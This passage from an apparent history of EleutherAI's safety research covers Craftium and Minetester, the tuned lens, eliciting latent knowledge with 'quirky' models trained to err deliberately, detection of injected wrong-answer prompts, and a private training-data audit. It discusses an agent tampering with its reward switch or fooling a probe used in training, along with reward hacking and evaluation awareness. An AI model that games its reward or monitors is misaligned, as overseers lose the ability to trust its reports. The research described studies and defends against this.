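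With agents acting at random, Malagón and colleagues measured about 2,747 steps per second for Craftium and 72 for MineDojo. At those speeds, a million steps would take Craftium about six minutes and MineDojo nearly four hours, not counting the time to train the network. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the two frameworks ran different tasks and some of Craftium's took place in very simple worlds. But a richer world slowed Craftium by only about 30%, far too little to explain the gap. The researchers did not include Minetester in the comparison.

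Craftium also reports five runs of a million steps each in which PPO agents learned to chop more than six trees per episode. These agents had to choose when to dig, and they earned nothing for seeing or approaching a tree. EleutherAI's finding that PPO did not work at all without help therefore probably depended on the details of its task. Craftium gave its agents a steel axe, a dense forest and only eight possible actions, which would have made lucky early successes much more common. Six "trees" may also mean only six pieces of trunk, because Craftium's example script for this kind of task gives a point for every block with "tree" in its name.

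The 2024 version listed support for several agents as future work, and the 2025 version added it through PettingZoo, another Farama Foundation interface. In one example, two unarmed agents fight in a closed cell. Each agent gains 1 point for each punch it lands and loses 0.1 points for each health point lost. At the time, Craftium could run only as many agents as the computer had processor cores. None of its example tasks tests for wireheading or corrigibility.

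The Craftium paper mentions neither Minetester nor EleutherAI. An early introductory page for the Craftium code acknowledges MineRL and links to two other projects that combine Minetest with Gymnasium, without naming them. Minetester may be one of the two. The frameworks' tree-chopping scripts are nearly identical, but both teams used the same modding interface, and this is the obvious way to write such a script with it.

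## The turn toward interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge

Interpretability had become EleutherAI's main safety work before Minetester came out. It had started earlier than the Minetester work, and the two overlapped. In early 2022, Stella Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist developed the tuned lens, a tool that shows a language model's provisional prediction partway through its computation. The project stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others got busy. By the start of 2023, EleutherAI reported, Nora Belrose had revived it and added several related projects.

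Alignment-MineTest's exploratory phase was due to end in December 2022. On 16 December, EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of language models ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. *Pythia* (2023) explains that the models share a consistent architecture and were trained on data in a consistent order, so researchers can compare how models of different sizes develop. Two papers cited the suite within a week, and nearly a dozen people at EleutherAI were soon working on interpretability papers.

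The tuned-lens paper followed in March 2023 and the Pythia paper in April. In May, Huebner acknowledged that most of the recent effort had gone to interpretability. The report on Minetester came out two months later. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code for EleutherAI's "quirky" language models, an experiment on ELK, dates from 22 September 2023, a few weeks before the last recorded change to the Minetest agents.

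### Why interpretability attracted the effort

In his May post, Huebner gave the official reasons for the turn toward interpretability. EleutherAI found the field tractable and easy to enter, and it was well equipped to support work on larger language models, which resemble the systems that companies deploy.

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was in a three-way tie for sixth place. Other organisations were now giving researchers access to large models, so EleutherAI felt free to study them, which it said had been its plan all along. Its experience in training models was still useful, because few independent groups could produce models like Pythia.

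Interpretability also attracted people. Belrose got involved after a friend told her about the channel for discussing the Pythia research. That channel later became so crowded that EleutherAI gave interpretability its own section of the server. A newcomer to interpretability could download a model and start work that evening, while someone joining Alignment-MineTest had to deal with a game engine, and the experiments that made the project interesting were still some way off.

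The Minetester report made the opposite case. EleutherAI said the project's primary motivation was alignment research on agents "outside of the current language modelling paradigm". This was a good reason to persist, because a model that only predicts text has no reward to seize while it is running and no operator to resist, so even understanding it completely might reveal little about wireheading. But the report also listed new Minecraft agents, such as Voyager, that were built on large language models. Research on agents and research on language models were already merging in 2023, and by 2026 researchers were finding reward hacking in language models themselves. Studying language models therefore turned out to be more relevant to agents than the Minetester team could have assumed, although EleutherAI's 2023 experiments did not involve agents.

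EleutherAI does not seem to have explained why the Minetest work stopped, so any account is inference. The most likely reason is a shortage of people. The July 2023 report ended with a call for volunteers, and the institute's rules favoured projects that people were already enthusiastic about. Money may also have mattered. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose to study interpretability and hire other researchers. Alignment-MineTest does not appear to have had comparable support. Huebner may also have come to think other work mattered more.

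### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano and his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the ELK problem in a 2021 report. Suppose, for example, that a shop trains a model to check bills by imitating a clerk who always makes the first digit of a total one too high. If asked whether 31 + 46 = 87, the model answers yes, because the clerk would have. But to predict the clerk's mistake, the model may first have worked out that the real total is 77. Anyone who can add will catch this error. If the sums were too hard for everyone in the shop, the only sign of the mistake might be inside the network, where an ELK method would have to find it.

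Asking a language model directly is an unreliable way to elicit its latent knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that language models learn to continue human writing, which often contains falsehoods. Further training on human ratings can make the problem worse, since raters may reward an answer that merely sounds right.

Some EleutherAI members had won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest for ELK proposals. For its experiments, the institute built on Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs almost no labelled answers. CCS takes the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for a statement and for its negation. It then searches for a way to convert them into two probabilities that add up to about 1. A second term in its objective favours confident answers, because assigning 0.5 to every statement would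 otherwise satisfy this rule.

This is attractive when nobody knows the right answers, but consistency is a weak test of truth. The probabilities of "The clerk would accept this total" and its negation also add up to 1, so CCS could satisfy its objective perfectly by finding the model's representation of the clerk's opinion.

### The tuned lens

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adds something to a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and a final matrix, W, converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An older technique by nostalgebraist, the logit lens, applies this final conversion to a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. It often fails because different layers can encode the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions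 from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned translation for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LayerNorm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ) W.

Here A_ℓ is a matrix, b_ℓ is a list of constants, and LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q. This divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and is zero when the predictions match. On one passage given to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens produced nothing sensible before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave readable predictions much earlier.

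The researchers also ran a type of test missing from the Minetester analysis. They found directions in the hidden state that mattered to the lens, erased them from the model, and measured how much the model's output changed. In a middle-sized Pythia model, directions that influenced the lens more also tended to influence the output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is better evidence than the gradient EleutherAI calculated for its tree-detecting neuron.

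One application came close to ELK. A language model may copy errors when its prompt includes examples with wrong answers. In three models, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions decoded from an early layer were right more often than the final answers, which fell to chance. The models apparently had information about the right answer that their output didn't show.

The lens also helped detect prompts into which an attacker had inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer. It separated these from normal prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler check on the hidden state of one middle layer did at least as well on eight.

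The tuned lens does not solve ELK by itself. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so if the model consistently gives a false answer, the lens learns to predict that answer. A method for recovering the model's knowledge therefore needs some other connection to the truth.

### The quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested such methods in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by building models whose answers they knew to be wrong in particular situations. They fine-tuned eight language models, six of them from Pythia, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a prompt and to make a systematic error, such as the clerk's mistake in addition, when "Bob" appeared. The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted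 sum of the activations in one layer, to tell true from false on Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true example a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, so it recovered 75% of the gap between those two. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

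This is a strong result because the probe could have learned to predict the model's answer instead of the truth. The two are the same on Alice's questions, which were the training data. Probes on later layers sometimes learned to predict the model's answer, but those on middle layers mostly tracked the truth. The researchers chose the layer using a rule that did not require Bob's answers.

The network seems to represent the truth even when Bob's error doesn't depend on it. In the addition dataset, his error depends on the true sum, so the model may have to compute that sum to reproduce the error, which could make the truth too easy to find. But in another dataset, Bob judges whether one sentence implies another by looking for words like "not" and "never", which requires no knowledge of the right answer. The best method recovered 86% of the gap there and 81% in addition.

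CCS did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, as its inventors intended. It also struggled with varied wording. In one model, mixing question formats reduced its result from 67% to roughly zero, while the best method fell only from 87% to 83%. Its one advantage was that it rarely learned to copy the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers without identifying the right answer. Their detector learned the typical activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged new ones that looked unusual. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Some of this accuracy could come from a reaction to the name Bob. The detector was less accurate on three datasets where the model's behavior differed less between the two names, which suggests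 that it was partly tracking behavior. It still did much better than guessing on those datasets.

Later researchers have tried other approaches. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The logit lens and other techniques recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's output, so the task was too easy to show that access to the model's internals is necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as earlier evidence that probes can recover correct answers, and trains a second persona inside the model to report what it knows.

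### Truthful probes and agents that tamper

The tree-chopping agent could not have supported an experiment like this because it makes no statements, so it gives no false answers to compare with what its network represents. The questions put to the quirky models had known correct answers, and 96 models are a much better sample than one policy.

But nothing a quirky model does affects its future reward, and it gives wrong answers because researchers trained it to. The hypothetical tree-cutting agent can affect its reward through a switch. A reliable probe could warn the operators that the trees were still standing. If the operators then made the probe's reading part of the reward, further training would favour any activations that made the probe report fallen trees, whether or not the agent had cut any. The agent could then influence the probe as well as the switch, which is the embedded-agency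 problem again. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes after the models had finished learning, so their results don't show whether a probe would stay reliable if its readings were used in training. A Minetest world with a reward switch would have been a reasonable place to test this.

### Huebner's work with OpenMined

Huebner's next published project was a demonstration with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing private data. He and Irina Bejan described it in a post that EleutherAI published on 31 October 2024. Evaluators outside AI companies usually have to judge a model by sending it questions. The demonstration tested whether they could examine a model's training data without being able to read the data itself.

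OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure. The evaluator first receives mock data with the same structure as the private data but none of its contents, then writes code to analyse it and tests the code. The developer reviews the code and can ask for changes. If the developer approves, the code runs on the private data, and the developer inspects the results before releasing them.

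EleutherAI played the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents, including some that the UK government's AI Safety Institute supplied because they contained sensitive biological information. The evaluator searched by keyword for three fairly harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, precision and recall were both 0.79, meaning that 79% of the documents returned were relevant and the search found 79% of all the relevant documents. For influenza, precision was 0.21 and recall was 0.57. For the respiratory virus RSV, precision was 0.11 and recall was 0.60, so about eight in nine of the documents returned were irrelevant.

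The search was deliberately simple, and it was enough to show that the data contained the three agents. The false alarms would matter more in a real audit. Here the evaluator received only a summary, and only EleutherAI, as the developer, could look at the flagged documents. The partners could also calculate precision and recall because they knew which documents were dangerous, but a real evaluator would not know this.

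A dishonest developer could also run the code on a cleaned-up copy of the data. OpenMined and EleutherAI left this problem for future work, writing that evaluators need assurance that the evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. Providing that assurance is a problem in verifiable computation, which Huebner had listed as a research direction in May 2023, so the demonstration fits his earlier interests.

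It appears to be the last work he published with the institute. By early December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page no longer listed Huebner or Shivanshu Purohit, so Biderman was the only one of the three original leaders still listed. The page listed no head of alignment.

### EleutherAI's safety work in late 2026

Belrose is now EleutherAI's head of interpretability, and her team covers much of the institute's safety research. The institute has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It aims, among other things, to develop safeguards that keep working after users fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It and FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, also run an accelerator for research on safer pretraining.

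EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is an example of this work. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the best filters, models scored close to chance on a test of that knowledge, with little effect on their other abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models scored below an unfiltered one. Filtering gave much less protection when the prompt contained the information, as it might if the model could search the web.

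The institute also studies behavioral failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (when a model recognizes that it is being tested). EleutherAI asks when a model's answer reflects what it knows, and when it reflects what the model has learned is safe or rewarded to say. This continues the ELK work and returns to the subject of reward, now as an influence on a model's answers rather than something an agent might seize.

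A copy of EleutherAI's *Alignment* page from September 2026 still listed Alignment-MineTest among its current projects, next to ELK. The listing is probably out of date, since EleutherAI's site index dates the last change to either project's page to 5 October 2023.
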